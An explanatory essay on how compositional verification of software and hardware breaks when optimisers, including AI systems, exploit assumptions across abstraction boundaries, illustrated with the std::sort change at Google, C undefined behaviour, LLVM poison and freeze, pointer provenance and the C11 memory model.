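# How compositional verification breaks when AI optimises across abstraction boundaries

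## Checking a system part by part, and how an optimiser can undo it

Compositional verification is a method for proving that a large computer system behaves as its designers intend. Engineers divide the system into parts and write a contract for each one, stating what the part may assume about its surroundings and what it must guarantee in return. They prove that each part meets its contract, then derive a property of the whole system from the contracts alone. The line between two parts, or between two layers such as a program and the processor that runs it, is called an abstraction boundary, and only the contract should be visible across it.

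The method belongs to formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to cover every possible input, whereas testing covers only a sample. The main obstacle is size. Ten parts with a thousand internal states each can have up to 10³⁰ combined states, far too many for a tool to visit, but checking the ten parts separately takes only a moment. Separate checks are enough only while each part relies on nothing about its neighbours beyond what their contracts guarantee. Optimisation tends to break this condition, because a compiler, an engineer or an AI system that rewrites code to raise a measured score can often make the code faster by relying on a fact about a neighbouring part that no contract mentions. The system may then be wrong, or it may still work but no longer be covered by the old proof.

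### Contracts and the rule that joins them

The oldest contracts describe a single program running alone. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) describes how Floyd-Hoare logic attaches to each command a precondition, which must hold before the command runs, and a postcondition, which holds afterwards. Bertrand Meyer later popularised the idea among programmers as "design by contract". In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the programmer writes a method's precondition after the word "requires" and its postcondition after "ensures". The verifier tries to prove the precondition wherever other code calls the method, and the postcondition just before the method returns. The caller is therefore responsible for the precondition and the method for the postcondition, and the verifier can check each without the other's code.

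Programs that run concurrently need more than pre- and postconditions, because one program can interfere with another while it is running. Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, described each process in a message-passing network by a pair of assertions modelled on pre- and postconditions. For processes that share memory, Jones (1983), in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*, added a rely-condition, which limits the changes a process must tolerate from others (for example, a shared number may only decrease), and a guarantee-condition, which limits the changes it may make itself. Before writing either process, the developer proves that each one's guarantee is at least as strong as what the other relies on. Earlier methods had proved the finished components first and then checked that the proofs did not interfere. Jones thought this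 unacceptable for large problems, because the final check could expose a wrong assumption after much other work had been based on it.

*Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) gives the standard definitions in current notation. A contract is a pair (P, Q), where P is the assumption and Q is the guarantee. A valid implementation satisfies P ⇒ Q, and a valid environment satisfies P. The contract (P, Q) can replace another contract (P′, Q′) if P′ ⇒ P and (Q ∨ ¬P) ⇒ (Q′ ∨ ¬P′). The replacement then assumes no more than the old contract and guarantees at least as much wherever the old assumption holds. An engineer can therefore swap in any part that meets the contract without redoing the proofs of the other parts.

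The basic rule for joining two parts is that if A guarantees G, and B guarantees H whenever G holds, then A and B together guarantee G and H.

When contracts (P, Q) and (P′, Q′) are composed, the general formula gives the joint guarantee (Q ∨ ¬P) ∧ (Q′ ∨ ¬P′) and the joint assumption (P ∧ P′) ∨ (P ∧ ¬Q) ∨ (P′ ∧ ¬Q′). Part A assumes nothing and guarantees G, so its contract is (true, G). Part B assumes G and guarantees H, so its contract is (G, H). The joint guarantee is then G ∧ (H ∨ ¬G), which simplifies to G ∧ H. The joint assumption is G ∨ ¬G ∨ (G ∧ ¬H), which is always true, so the pair needs nothing from outside.

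Checking parts separately is harder when A and B each rely on the other. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) shows the difficulty with two processes. One repeatedly copies the variable d into c, the other copies c into d, and both variables start at 0. Suppose the first process guarantees that c is always 0 provided d is always 0, and the second guarantees that d is always 0 provided c is. Circular reasoning gives the right answer here, since both variables do stay at 0. Now suppose the processes instead guarantee that each variable eventually equals 1 provided the other does. Each process still meets its own guarantee, but the same circular argument wrongly concludes that both variables reach 1, when in fact both stay at 0.

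The difference comes from when each property can fail. "Always 0" can fail only at a definite instant, and the first process to break it would have to do so while its own assumption still held, which its contract forbids. "Eventually 1" does not fail at any particular instant, so no process is the first to break it. A sound circular rule therefore needs the extra condition that each guarantee may fail only after the matching assumption has failed. This condition is easiest to use when the assumptions are safety properties, meaning properties that can become false only at a definite moment.

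Not everyone thinks that checking a system part by part saves work. Lamport's *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder* asks when a theorem for splitting proofs is worth using. One answer, from his earlier work with Abadi, is that splitting helps when the assumption about a neighbouring part is much simpler than a full description of that part. Optimising across a boundary therefore reduces the benefit even when the dependencies are openly declared. The more facts an optimised part uses about its neighbour, the closer its assumption comes to a copy of the neighbour's code, and the less work the split saves.

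### Refinement, and the layers from source code to physics

Contracts join parts at one level. To move between levels, from a design to something that implements it, engineers use refinement. Write Beh(x) for the set of all behaviours that x allows. The new version refines the old one when

Beh(new) ⊆ Beh(old).

A new version of a program refines the old one if it does only what the old one allowed, though it may do less. Refinement is transitive, so if the machine code refines the compiler's output and that output refines the source program, the machine code also refines the source program. Any statement about every single behaviour, such as "the result is never negative", therefore holds for the machine code if it holds for the source program, but a property that compares several behaviours, such as secrecy, can fail in the machine code even when the source program has it.

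A typical chain starts with source code, which a compiler translates into one or more intermediate representations (its internal languages) and then into machine instructions. The instruction set is the contract between software and processor. Below it, register-transfer level (RTL) code describes the chip's logic clock cycle by clock cycle, and design tools turn that into gates and wires laid out on silicon. The bottom layer is physics. Each layer makes assumptions about its neighbours. Languages such as C++ have undefined behaviour, meaning actions whose results the language does not define, and a compiler may assume that these never happen. A digital circuit assumes that each input wire carries a 0 or a 1. Abadi and Lamport point out that a voltage of one half puts the output outside any intended range, and that a hardware queue whose inputs change at the wrong moment can enter a metastable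 state and behave unpredictably.

Benveniste and colleagues observe that designers at one layer typically rely on implicit and often hidden assumptions about the others, and nobody can compare a layer's real properties with an assumption that was never written down. They add that a component's published interface generally does not tell others enough to build on it safely. An optimiser therefore finds gaps that were already in the design.

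An optimisation can rely on a fact about another component and still be proved correct, provided someone writes the fact down. In an example from Abadi and Lamport, two processes compute a greatest common divisor by subtraction. One replaces a by a − b whenever a is larger, and the other replaces b by b − a whenever b is larger. A more practical version of the first process copies b into a private variable, then compares and subtracts in a separate step. On its own, this version does not refine the original, because if b changed between the two steps, the process would subtract an outdated value, which the original never does. In this system the change is harmless, because the second process alters b only when b is larger than a. Abadi and Lamport state this as an explicit assumption ("b does not change while a > b"), and their rule requires a proof that the second process satisfies it.

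### A sort and its caller

In the next example, nobody writes the fact down. Part A sorts records by a numerical key. Its contract G requires it to return the same records with their keys in ascending order, but doesn't specify the order of records with equal keys. Part B calls the sort and must report the record that arrived first for each key (requirement H). If the records arrive in the order (2,a), (1,b), (2,c), the cautious version of B sorts them, looks up the arrival times of all the records with each key in a log, and reports b for key 1 and a for key 2. This version satisfies H with any sort that satisfies G.

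The current sort happens to keep equal keys in arrival order, so it returns b, a, c. An optimiser that tries variants of B and times them will find that it can delete the lookup and take the first record in each group. Every test passes, and so would a complete comparison of the old and new systems over all inputs, because their outputs are identical.

The program is still correct, but the proof no longer works. B now guarantees H only if G holds and equal keys keep their arrival order, an unstated assumption we can call E. A's contract guarantees G, but no contract guarantees E, so the joining rule no longer yields H. An engineer could prove E from the sort's code, but that proof would tie B to this particular sort, which could then no longer be replaced without checking E again.

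Later someone installs a faster sort, which returns b, c, a. The keys are in order, so the new sort satisfies G and its own proof succeeds. But B now reports c for key 2, so the program is wrong even though the change respected every contract. The program fails because B had come to depend on the old sort, and the new sort refines the contract but not the old sort.

A verifier that rechecked the optimised B against G would have rejected it. The defect gets through when people accept B on other evidence, such as tests, and assume the old proof still applies.

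Jones described a version of this problem in 1983. Suppose two operations run one after the other, both specified in terms of sets, and a developer then chooses to represent the sets as lists. The second operation might now require its list to be in order. Nobody could have checked that earlier, because sets have no order. For Jones, "the only cost" was to repeat one proof, which is fair when a developer has just made the choice and knows which proof it affects. But if an automatic search makes many such choices and records none of them, nobody knows which proofs to repeat.

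### Replacing std::sort

The sort example has a well-documented counterpart in std::sort, the C++ library's sorting function. The C++ standard does not specify the order in which std::sort leaves equal elements. *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* (Kutenin, 2022) describes how engineers at Google prepared to replace the version in libc++, the C++ library of the LLVM compiler project. The replacement kept to the contract and showed savings of about 50% in benchmarks on random arrangements of integers.

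Still, Google's code had come to depend on how the old sort ordered ties. Kutenin cites Hyrum's Law, the observation that with enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody". To find the dependencies before the switch, the team changed the debug version of the library to shuffle the data just before each sort. Shuffling cannot break a caller that relies only on the contract, so any test that began to fail depended on something the contract did not promise. After dozens of runs of all the tests at Google, the engineers counted a couple of thousand that depended on the order of ties in sorting and related functions. Fixing them took about a year. Kutenin (2023) mentions hundreds of thousands of calls and two years of fixing in the summary of a later talk, *A Long Journey of Changing std::sort Implementation at Scale*.

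Many of the failures came from "golden tests", which compare a program's output with a stored copy and so fail at any difference, harmful or not. The couple of thousand failing tests therefore show how far reliance on tie order had spread, but are little guide to how many programs would have gone wrong. Kutenin reports separately that the effort turned up several hundred bugs, some of them critical. Because of the danger in production, the team put the old sort back in a couple of places while the teams concerned migrated. During a gradual rollout, two machines might order the same data differently, or a compression routine might produce a checksum that a service with the older library rejects.

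Some callers moved to std::stable_sort, whose contract does include E. In Kutenin's benchmarks it ran 10–15% slower than std::sort and needed extra memory in proportion to the input. Writing the assumption into the contract had these drawbacks in this one case, but Kutenin thinks stable sorting is the right default in languages such as Python, Java and Rust.

Other bugs were the caller's fault, because the caller broke an assumption that the contract does state. A caller may supply its own comparison function, which must obey a few rules, such as never counting an element as smaller than itself. One inner loop in the fast version of the sort runs along the array without checking for the end, because a valid comparison is bound to stop it. Kutenin shows a program with an invalid comparison that sorts 30 elements without trouble but crashes on 31, the size at which libc++ switched from a simple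 algorithm to the fast one. Checking the rules in full takes time proportional to the cube of the number of elements, so the team checked at most 20 elements per call. LLVM's *Add strict weak ordering checks to sorting algorithms* brought checks of this kind into libc++ in June 2023. Vaish (2022), *std::sort*, had added the new partitioning step six months earlier, for arithmetic types only.

### Three ways to fail

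People made the assumptions in Google's code mostly by accident, but AI optimisers can gain performance by making more of them. *Learning to Formulate* (2026) says that designing a system layer by layer "stays solvable by giving up cross-layer interactions", and a search can recover the performance lost that way. *ForgeSystem* (2026) does this deliberately. Its agents build a separate product for each situation of use, removing general-purpose layers and interfaces and treating what used to vary at run time as known in advance. *GenAI for Systems* (Tschand, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 275 papers on software, processor architecture and chip design, found that generative AI "consistently breaks layer boundaries" while contracts and feedback remain mostly local.

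The most direct failure is to rely on an unstated assumption, as the caller of the sort did. This usually invalidates the proof first, and the code becomes incorrect later, when a neighbouring part changes. The remedy is to state the assumption. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI agent can do so. If the fast version g of a function f works only on sorted lists, the agent writes "the list is sorted" as a testable condition P and proves that f(x) = g(x) for every x satisfying P. The program can then test P on each call and fall back to f when P is false, or drop the test if the callers guarantee P, which makes P part of the contract. A small example is a routine in libc++ that Kutenin attributes to reinforcement learning (machine learning by trial and reward). It sorts three numbers in 17 instructions where the obvious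 code takes 18. After the routine puts two of the numbers in order, the next step takes 7 instructions instead of 8 because it assumes those two are already sorted, and a comment above that step states the assumption.

When no one can list the assumptions, it may be enough to check every answer. Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, had an AI agent write solvers for narrow families of logic puzzles, at an average cost of $37 each. Even including the time spent checking, the solvers ran about five times as fast as general ones because they exploited what their inputs had in common. One, for example, detects that its formulas are about placing rooks on a chessboard. Nobody needs to trust the solvers, because a small verified program checks each answer. However, few parts of a computer system produce answers that are so easy to check.

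An optimiser can also change something the contract never mentions. The new sort changed the order of ties, and an optimiser could also change running time or memory use. The changed part keeps its proof, and so does any system whose other parts stayed within their contracts, but the proof never covered what changed, which users may have cared about. Ye and colleagues warn that an agent can satisfy an incomplete specification while dropping behaviour that the specification omits. They avoid this by taking the existing program as the specification and requiring equal results on every input, though they acknowledge that equality can be stricter than callers need. For std::sort it would have been too strict, because it would fix the order of ties and so forbid a replacement that the standard allows.

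Finally, two parts can rely on different readings of the same contract. Each part may be validly proved against its own reading, but the step that combines the proofs is then invalid, even if the program never misbehaves. The C++ standard once required sorting to take on the order of n log n comparisons "on average". A library author could take this to mean an average over random inputs, which plain quicksort satisfies. A caller who sorts input from strangers might assume the bound covers that input too. Kutenin wrote a comparison function that makes up the values as the sort runs, and with it the original C++ library sort needed 10,262,323 comparisons for 6,400 elements, more than a hundred times n log n. The 2011 standard required the bound in the worst case, but libc++, begun earlier, met it only with LLVM 14. The disagreement did little harm in practice. After the repair, one in several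 thousand sorting calls at Google reached the fallback added to meet the bound, with no measurable gain in speed. The old reading mattered mainly when someone could choose the input to slow the program down.

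## Compiler passes that are correct alone and wrong together

A disagreement about what a contract means can do more harm inside a compiler than it did in the sorting library, because the compiler can turn a program that breaks no rule into wrong machine code. A compiler runs many passes, each of which rewrites the program a little, and its developers usually judge each pass separately. Much of the trouble comes from rules about what a program must never do, because those rules permit many of an optimiser's rewrites.

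### Undefined behaviour as a contract

In C, undefined behaviour includes dividing by zero, reading through a null pointer and overflowing a signed integer. In effect, the programmer guarantees that these things never happen, and the compiler relies on that guarantee when it rewrites the code.

*Towards Optimization-Safe Systems* (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, 2013) divides these rules into two groups. Some cover plain mistakes, such as using memory after freeing it. Others cover operations whose behaviour differs between processors. Shifting a 32-bit 1 left by 32 places gives 0 on ARM and PowerPC processors but 1 on x86. If C required the same answer everywhere, compilers for x86 would have to add a check to every 32-bit shift unless they could prove it was by fewer than 32 places. C leaves the result undefined, so they can omit the check.

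The definition of refinement covers undefined behaviour. If the old program has undefined behaviour on some input, it allows every behaviour on that input, so any new version refines it there. On all other inputs, the new version must not introduce undefined behaviour.

In 2009 this freedom turned a mild bug in the Linux kernel into a security hole. A function in the driver for virtual network devices read a field through a pointer called `tun` (`tun->sk`) and only afterwards tested whether the pointer was null, in which case it returned an error. Reading through a null pointer is undefined behaviour, so the GCC compiler could assume after the read that `tun` was not null. GCC therefore deleted the test as redundant.

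A null pointer refers to address zero, and the kernel normally forbids access to that page of memory, so the read would have stopped the process before it did further harm. But if an attacker made the page accessible, the read would succeed. The test would then have caught the null pointer. With the test removed, the function went on to write to an address based on `tun`. MITRE's *CVE-2009-1897* (2009), the entry for this flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, lists kernel versions 2.6.30 and 2.6.30.1 and warns that a local user could gain privileges. The flaw appears only when the kernel is built without the GCC option `-fno-delete-null-pointer-checks`, which tells the compiler not to assume that a pointer is non-null because the code has already read through it.

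The C standard permits what GCC did here. The kernel code had broken the standard's contract one line earlier, so even a perfect proof that GCC preserves the meaning of C programs would have allowed the deletion. The option brings the contract closer to what the programmers intended. Wang and colleagues point out that such options make the code slower, cover only some kinds of undefined behaviour and may mean something else in another compiler.

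### How much code depends on the wrong contract

Wang and colleagues built a tool called STACK to find similar cases automatically. They compare C with an imaginary dialect, C*, in which the undefined operations have the results many programmers expect. For instance, a null pointer is address zero, and an integer that overflows wraps around to the other end of its range. They call a piece of code "unstable" if C allows the compiler to rewrite it in a way that C* would not.

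STACK looks for such code by optimising the program twice. For a piece of code e, let R(x) mean that the program reaches e on input x, and let Δ(x) mean that the program does nothing undefined on x. STACK first asks a constraint solver whether any input satisfies R(x). If none does, e is dead code even in C*, and STACK removes it without a warning. Otherwise it asks whether any input satisfies

R(x) ∧ Δ(x).

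If no input reaches e while satisfying Δ, the program can reach e only by doing something undefined, so STACK issues a warning. In the kernel example, the program reaches the error return only if `tun` is null, but Δ requires `tun` not to be null because of the earlier read, so no input satisfies both. STACK uses a similar query to find expressions that a compiler can simplify because of undefined behaviour, such as the overflow test `p + 100 < p`, which a compiler may replace with "false".

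Computing R and Δ for a whole program would take too long, so STACK analyses one function at a time and considers only the undefined operations that must run before e. It therefore misses some unstable code, but Wang and colleagues prove that C allows a compiler to remove or simplify any code STACK reports.

Between July 2012 and March 2013, STACK was run on widely used systems software, and developers confirmed and fixed 160 new bugs that it found, 32 of them in the Linux kernel. STACK also found at least one piece of unstable code in 3,471 (40%) of the 8,575 Debian Wheezy packages that contained C or C++ code.

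The 40% is not a count of packages with dangerous bugs. The researchers examined all 68 reports for the Postgres database, and its developers promptly fixed 9 bugs. Compilers from Intel and PathScale already deleted another 29 checks. A further 26 were "time bombs", which no compiler in the study yet turned into a fault, and the remaining 4 were redundant tests that a compiler could safely drop.

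As compilers improve, they can delete checks that earlier versions kept. Wang and colleagues tried six typical unstable checks on successive versions of GCC. The last 2.x version, from 2001, deleted one of them, and the 2013 version deleted five.

A change of processor can have the same effect. Postgres needed to detect the division of −2⁶³ by −1, because the answer, 2⁶³, is just too large for a 64-bit signed integer. The code divided first and then checked for the negative result that wraparound would give. On 32-bit x86 processors, a library routine did the division and returned that result. On 64-bit x86 processors, the division instruction stops the program instead, so anyone able to submit a database query could crash the server. The developers' fix tested whether a number and its negation had the same sign, but negating −2⁶³ is also undefined, and STACK flagged the fix as another time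 bomb.

### Poison

In all these cases the program broke the contract. A compiler can also miscompile a program that keeps the contract, if one pass introduces undefined behaviour and another exploits it.

*Pointers Are Complicated II* (Jung, 2020) gives the example of a loop that adds i + j to a total n times. To save work, a compiler pass might compute i + j once, before the loop. But if n is 0, the original never computes i + j, so a caller may pass two numbers whose sum overflows. The new version adds them anyway, and the overflow is undefined behaviour in C. The processor would only produce a number that is never used, but a later pass might spot the overflow, conclude that this part of the program can never run, and delete it.

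The LLVM compiler avoids this problem because its passes work on LLVM's own intermediate representation (IR), where the addition produces a special value called poison if it overflows, instead of immediately making the program's behaviour undefined. Most calculations with poison give poison again. The behaviour becomes undefined only if the program uses poison in certain ways, for instance as the address for a write. When n is 0, the early sum is poison but nothing uses it, so moving the addition is correct in LLVM's IR even though it would be wrong in C.

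LLVM also has a weaker special value, undef, which stands for an arbitrary value of the right type. *Taming Undefined Behavior in LLVM* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2017) explains why undef alone is not enough. One desirable optimisation simplifies a + b > a to b > 0. Suppose a is the largest possible integer and b is 1. If the overflowing sum were undef, the original test would be false whatever value undef took, because no integer can be larger than the largest one. The simplified test, 1 > 0, is true, so the simplification would be wrong. If the sum is poison instead, the original comparison is also poison, so either answer is acceptable.

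Undef causes difficulty because it can take a different value each time the program uses it. If x is undef, 2x is always even, but x + x may be odd. A pass that replaces 2x with x + x therefore allows results that the original program did not. Lee and colleagues found that LLVM made replacements of this sort.

### Two passes that need opposite rules

They also found two standard passes that cannot both be correct, because they require different behaviour when a program branches on poison, that is, when the condition of an "if" is poison.

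Loop unswitching moves a test out of a loop when the answer is the same every time round. It changes

`while (c) { if (c2) A else B }`

into

`if (c2) { while (c) A } else { while (c) B }`

so that the program tests c2 only once. If c is false from the start, the original never tests c2, but the new version does. When c2 is poison, this is harmless only if branching on poison means choosing either side at random. If branching on poison were undefined, the pass would have introduced undefined behaviour into a correct program.

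Global value numbering looks for expressions that must have the same value and computes only one of them. Take the code

`t = x + 1; if (t == y) { w = x + 1; foo(w); }`

Inside the braces, w equals t and t equals y, so the pass can delete w and call `foo(y)`. Suppose y is poison and x is an ordinary number, so that comparing t with y gives poison. If a branch on poison could take either path, the original could enter the braces and pass an ordinary number to `foo`, while the new version would pass poison. The pass is therefore correct only if branching on poison is undefined behaviour, because the original's behaviour is then already undefined at the `if`.

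A developer could prove either pass correct by picking the rule that suits it. The two proofs would not combine, because they would be about different languages. Write Beh₁ for a program's behaviours when branching on poison is a random choice, and Beh₂ for its behaviours when it is undefined. If unswitching turns program a into b, and value numbering then turns b into c, the proofs give

Beh₁(b) ⊆ Beh₁(a) and Beh₂(c) ⊆ Beh₂(b).

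Refinement is transitive only if Beh means the same thing throughout, so we can't conclude anything about how c relates to a. Lee and colleagues cite bug reports in which the combination led LLVM to generate wrong machine code. They say that LLVM's developers almost always fixed a problem once someone could show such a miscompilation. But the underlying inconsistencies had been hard to fix, they add, because no one would accept a change that ruled out too many existing optimisations.

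The paper's solution makes branching on poison undefined, as value numbering requires, and adds an instruction called freeze for loop unswitching. Freeze leaves an ordinary value unchanged. If its input is poison, it returns an arbitrary ordinary value, and every later use of the result gets that same value. Loop unswitching now writes `if (freeze(c2))` in front of the two loops. If c2 is poison, the program enters one loop or the other. When c is false, the choice doesn't matter because neither loop's body would run. When c is true, the original program would have branched on poison, so the new version is allowed to do anything.

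Lee and colleagues changed only 578 lines of LLVM to settle the rule, and running times on the standard SPEC CPU 2006 benchmarks stayed within 1.6% of what they had been. To look for remaining conflicts, they generated every possible function of three instructions on two-bit integers and checked the optimised versions with Alive, the forerunner of the tool Alive2. They found no miscompilations, though they list a few other LLVM transformations that remained incorrect in theory.

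The new instruction also restricts later passes. No pass may duplicate a freeze, because two freezes of the same poison value can produce different numbers. This rules out moving a frozen calculation into a loop that seldom runs, which would otherwise save time. CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, avoids the conflict more simply. Branching on an undefined value is undefined in its IR, and it does not perform loop unswitching.

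In January 2017 a developer with the username aqjune (2017), in *Fix introduction of UB when hoisted condition may be undef or poison*, submitted the change to loop unswitching, and freeze is now part of LLVM. Lee and colleagues had also proposed removing undef, because they thought that developers could not reason reliably about two such values at once. LLVM has kept it. In a copy from January 2026, LLVM's manual on undefined behaviour still describes both values and ranks them:

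immediate undefined behaviour > poison > undef > freeze(poison) > an ordinary value.

A pass can safely replace something with an item further to the right, but not with one further to the left. Lee and colleagues describe how LLVM used to break this rule by simplifying "x if c is true, otherwise undef" to just x. This is wrong because x might be poison, which is further to the left than undef. The mistake is easy to make because undef can be any ordinary value, so x seems like a valid choice.

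### When two equal addresses are not interchangeable

Jung's main example applies three optimisations to a program with no undefined behaviour. Chung-Kil Hur, one of the researchers behind freeze, had presented it in a talk after it came up during work on a mathematical specification of LLVM.

The program has two arrays, p and q, of one byte each, and q contains 0. It stores the address just past the end of p as the integer ip, and the address of q as the integer iq. If the two integers are equal, which they are when the compiler has placed q directly after p in memory, the program turns iq back into a pointer, writes 10 through it, and prints the content of q. It therefore prints either 10 or nothing. LLVM can change the code inside the "if" as follows.

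| Change | Where the program writes 10 | What it prints |
|---|---|---|
| None (the source program) | `(char*)iq` | `q[0]` |
| Replace iq with the equal integer ip, and ip with its definition | `(char*)(uintptr_t)(p+1)` | `q[0]` |
| Delete the conversion from pointer to integer and back | `p+1` | `q[0]` |
| Assume that a write through p+1 cannot change q | `p+1` | `0` |

The final program prints 0 or nothing, and the original could never print 0.

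Compilers make the assumption in the last row all the time. In C and in LLVM's IR, a program may calculate the address just past the end of p but may not read or write there through a pointer derived from p. So even when `p+1` and q are the same address, a program may change q only through a pointer derived from q. A pointer therefore carries a record of which object it came from as well as its address. Jung and others call this record provenance. It exists only in the rules of the language, and the processor works only with the address.

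Each change in the table is correct under some rule about provenance, but no single rule allows all of them. Assuming that q has not changed requires pointers to have provenance. Deleting the conversion to an integer and back requires integers to have it too, since otherwise the conversion would lose it. But replacing iq with ip requires integers not to have provenance, because the program has compared only their numerical values.

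To repair this, LLVM has to give up one of the changes. Removing provenance from pointers would disable all but the simplest methods for working out which writes can affect which variables. Jung thinks compiler developers would reject that as too slow, though he knows of no systematic measurements. Giving provenance to integers would interfere with basic arithmetic, including the rule that x − x is 0. He therefore recommends keeping provenance for pointers only, which means that compilers can't in general delete a conversion from a pointer to an integer and back. The same view appears in a proposal to the C standards committee and in a report in LLVM's bug tracker (number 34548). When Jung wrote, in December 2020, LLVM still made all three changes and its community had not chosen which to give up. GCC's developers had made the same mistake.

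The example is contrived, and neither Jung nor Lee and colleagues estimate how often such conflicts affect ordinary programs. But it shows that carefully checking every pass against the written documentation may not be enough. Jung notes that someone could read LLVM's reference manual and conclude that each of the three changes was correct.

### Two threads

With threads, one part of a program can see another part's unfinished work, and this brings further ways for a harmless change to go wrong. Boehm (2005), in *Threads Cannot Be Implemented As a Library*, starts from a standard example. The variables x and y are both 0. One thread runs

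`x = 1; r1 = y;`

and the other runs

`y = 1; r2 = x;`

Suppose the computer runs these four steps one at a time, keeping each thread's steps in order. If x = 1 comes before y = 1, the second thread reads x after both writes, so r2 is 1. If y = 1 comes first, r1 is 1 for the same reason. So r1 and r2 cannot both be 0.

Suppose the compiler swaps the first thread's two statements. They involve different variables, so the thread on its own still ends in the same state. But the four steps can now run in the order r1 = y, y = 1, r2 = x, x = 1, which leaves both r1 and r2 at 0. The swap is therefore a correct refinement of the first thread alone, but not of the two threads together.

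Compilers make such swaps because an early read can save time. Similarly, an x86 processor puts a write into a buffer and may carry out a later read before other threads can see the write. According to Boehm, practically every realistic language implementation therefore allows both results to be 0.

Language designers responded by weakening the contract. The standard for Pthreads, a widely used thread library for C, forbids programmers to let one thread read or change a memory location while another may be changing it. Programmers follow this rule by using locks, which let only one thread at a time into a section of code. If they do, no thread can observe the order in which another made its changes between lock operations. But the C language did not mention threads at the time, so compilers did not have to preserve the rule. Boehm describes three ways a compiler could break it.

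One concerns the meaning of the rule itself. Suppose one thread runs `if (x == 1) ++y;` and the other runs `if (y == 1) ++x;`, again with both variables starting at 0. Neither condition is true, so neither thread changes anything and the program obeys the rule. But a compiler that doesn't account for threads may turn the first statement into `++y; if (x != 1) --y;`, which has the same effect in a single thread, and rewrite the second the same way. Both variables can then end up as 1. The rule is therefore circular, because whether the program breaks it depends on which rewrites the compiler may make, and that depends on whether the program breaks the rule. Boehm considers this rewrite far-fetched and knew of no actual failure from it.

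Compilers also add writes to variables where the source code has none. For example, a 17-bit field and a 15-bit field may share a 32-bit word. Few processors can write 17 bits at once, so the compiled code reads the whole word, changes the 17 bits and writes all 32 back. If another thread updates the 15-bit field between the read and the write, that update is lost, even though the two threads never access the same field in the source code.

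In the most serious case, a loop repeatedly updates a shared variable x. The program takes a lock around each update, but only if a second thread exists. A compiler that optimises for a single thread can speed up the loop by keeping x in a register, a storage slot inside the processor. The compiler has no information about what the lock function does, so it copies the register to x before each call that takes or releases the lock, and reads x again afterwards.

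This optimisation is correct for a single thread. With two threads, the first may release the lock and read x back into its register. The second then takes the lock, updates x and releases it. Just before the first thread takes the lock again, it overwrites x with its old value, and the second thread's update is lost. Boehm knew of at least four compilers that had made this optimisation at some time, three of them production compilers, and had personally run into an intermittent failure it caused.

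Morisset, Pawan and Zappa Nardelli describe compiler bugs in which the output is correct as sequential code and fails only when it interacts with other threads. Tests rarely expose these bugs because the failures depend on the exact timing of the threads. The researchers' tool avoids this problem by using differential testing of sequential code to find the bugs.

### A shared contract for threads, and what it failed to allow

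Boehm concluded that the language definition had to include rules for what threads may do. The 2011 C and C++ standards added such a contract, known as the C11 memory model. A program has a data race if two threads can access the same ordinary variable without coordination and at least one of them changes it. A program with a data race has undefined behaviour. A program without one behaves as if its threads took turns, one step at a time, unless it uses "atomic" variables, which threads may share without locks.

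The designers included atomic variables for speed. Boehm had shown why someone might want them, using a program that searches for prime numbers on a four-processor machine. With ordinary locks, several threads were no faster than one thread without locks, but versions without locks gained substantially from the extra processors.

LLVM's designers adopted the C/C++11 memory model for their IR with a change that made two more optimisations incompatible. *Weak Memory Concurrency in C/C++11 and LLVM* (Vafeiadis, 2017) describes a program that reads a shared variable x if a condition c holds, then takes a lock and reads x again. One pass reads x before checking c and discards the value if c is false. Another pass reuses the earlier value instead of reading x again under the lock. If c is false, the source program reads x only while it holds the lock, but the optimised program reads it only before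 taking the lock, when another thread may be changing it.

C11 forbids the early read because it can introduce a race that the source program didn't have. It allows the reuse because if another thread could have changed x between two reads in the source program, the first read would already have been a race. LLVM has the opposite rules. It allows the early read, so it can't treat every earlier read as evidence that x was safe from other threads, and it must forbid the reuse. A compiler can follow either set of rules, but if it combines LLVM's early read with C11's reuse, the lock no longer protects x.

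*Common Compiler Optimisations are Invalid in the C11 Memory Model* (Vafeiadis, Balabonski and colleagues, 2015) shows that some standard optimisations are invalid even within the C11 model, and traces most of its examples to a circularity that the model allows. Suppose Boehm's two threads, each of which sets its variable to 1 only if the other variable is 1, use atomic variables with the weakest ordering, called relaxed. C11 allows both variables to end up as 1, because its rules don't exclude the case where each thread reads a 1 that exists only because the other thread read a 1.

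The researchers used the circle to break an optimisation that ought to be completely safe, which is to run two pieces of code one after the other instead of at the same time. In their example, a is an ordinary variable, x and y are relaxed atomic variables, and all three start at 0:

- Thread 1: `a = 1`
- Thread 2: if x is 1 and a is 1, set y to 1
- Thread 3: if y is 1, set x to 1

Thread 2 reads a only if x is 1. In C11, a read of an ordinary variable can return only a value whose write "happens before" the read, either earlier in the same thread or through coordination between threads. Nothing coordinates threads 1 and 2, so if thread 2 read a, it would get 0 and would not write to y. Thread 3 would then not write to x, so x would still be 0 and thread 2 could not have read a. The only possible result is a = 1 and x = y = 0.

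If a compiler moves thread 1's statement to the start of thread 2, the write to a happens before the read, so the read can return 1. Nothing then breaks the circle, and C11 allows a = x = y = 1. The new program is less concurrent than the old one but can produce a result that the old one could not, so the change is wrong by the definition of refinement.

Vafeiadis and colleagues found similar problems when a compiler moves ordinary memory accesses into a locked section, strengthens the coordination between threads, or fixes the order in which it evaluates an expression. Every compiler has to do the last of these. Morisset and colleagues had earlier proved that many optimisations are valid in C11, but their proof covered only reordering and removing ordinary accesses.

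These examples show a problem with proving compilers correct, but they do not mean that compiled programs go wrong. As far as Vafeiadis and colleagues knew, no modern processor produces the circle, and the usual translation of their example into machine code for x86, ARM or Power gives only the expected results. But a compiler developer cannot prove that each pass respects C11 and then combine the proofs, because some passes do not respect it. The researchers describe this as "preventing compositional reasoning about compiler passes". The developer instead has to consider the passes together with the processor that will run the program.

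They tried several repairs, checking nearly all the results with the proof assistant Coq, and each had a drawback:

- The model can drop the requirement that an ordinary read see only a write that happens before it. All the intended optimisations then become valid, but programmers lose the guarantee that a program without races behaves as if its steps took turns.
- It can forbid all circles of this general shape. Programmers keep their guarantee, but compilers may no longer move an atomic read past an atomic write. On ARM and Power processors, programs would need an extra instruction between every shared read and the shared write after it.
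- It can forbid only those circles that involve ordinary variables. But compilers then may not move an ordinary read past an ordinary write, a restriction that compiler developers might not accept.

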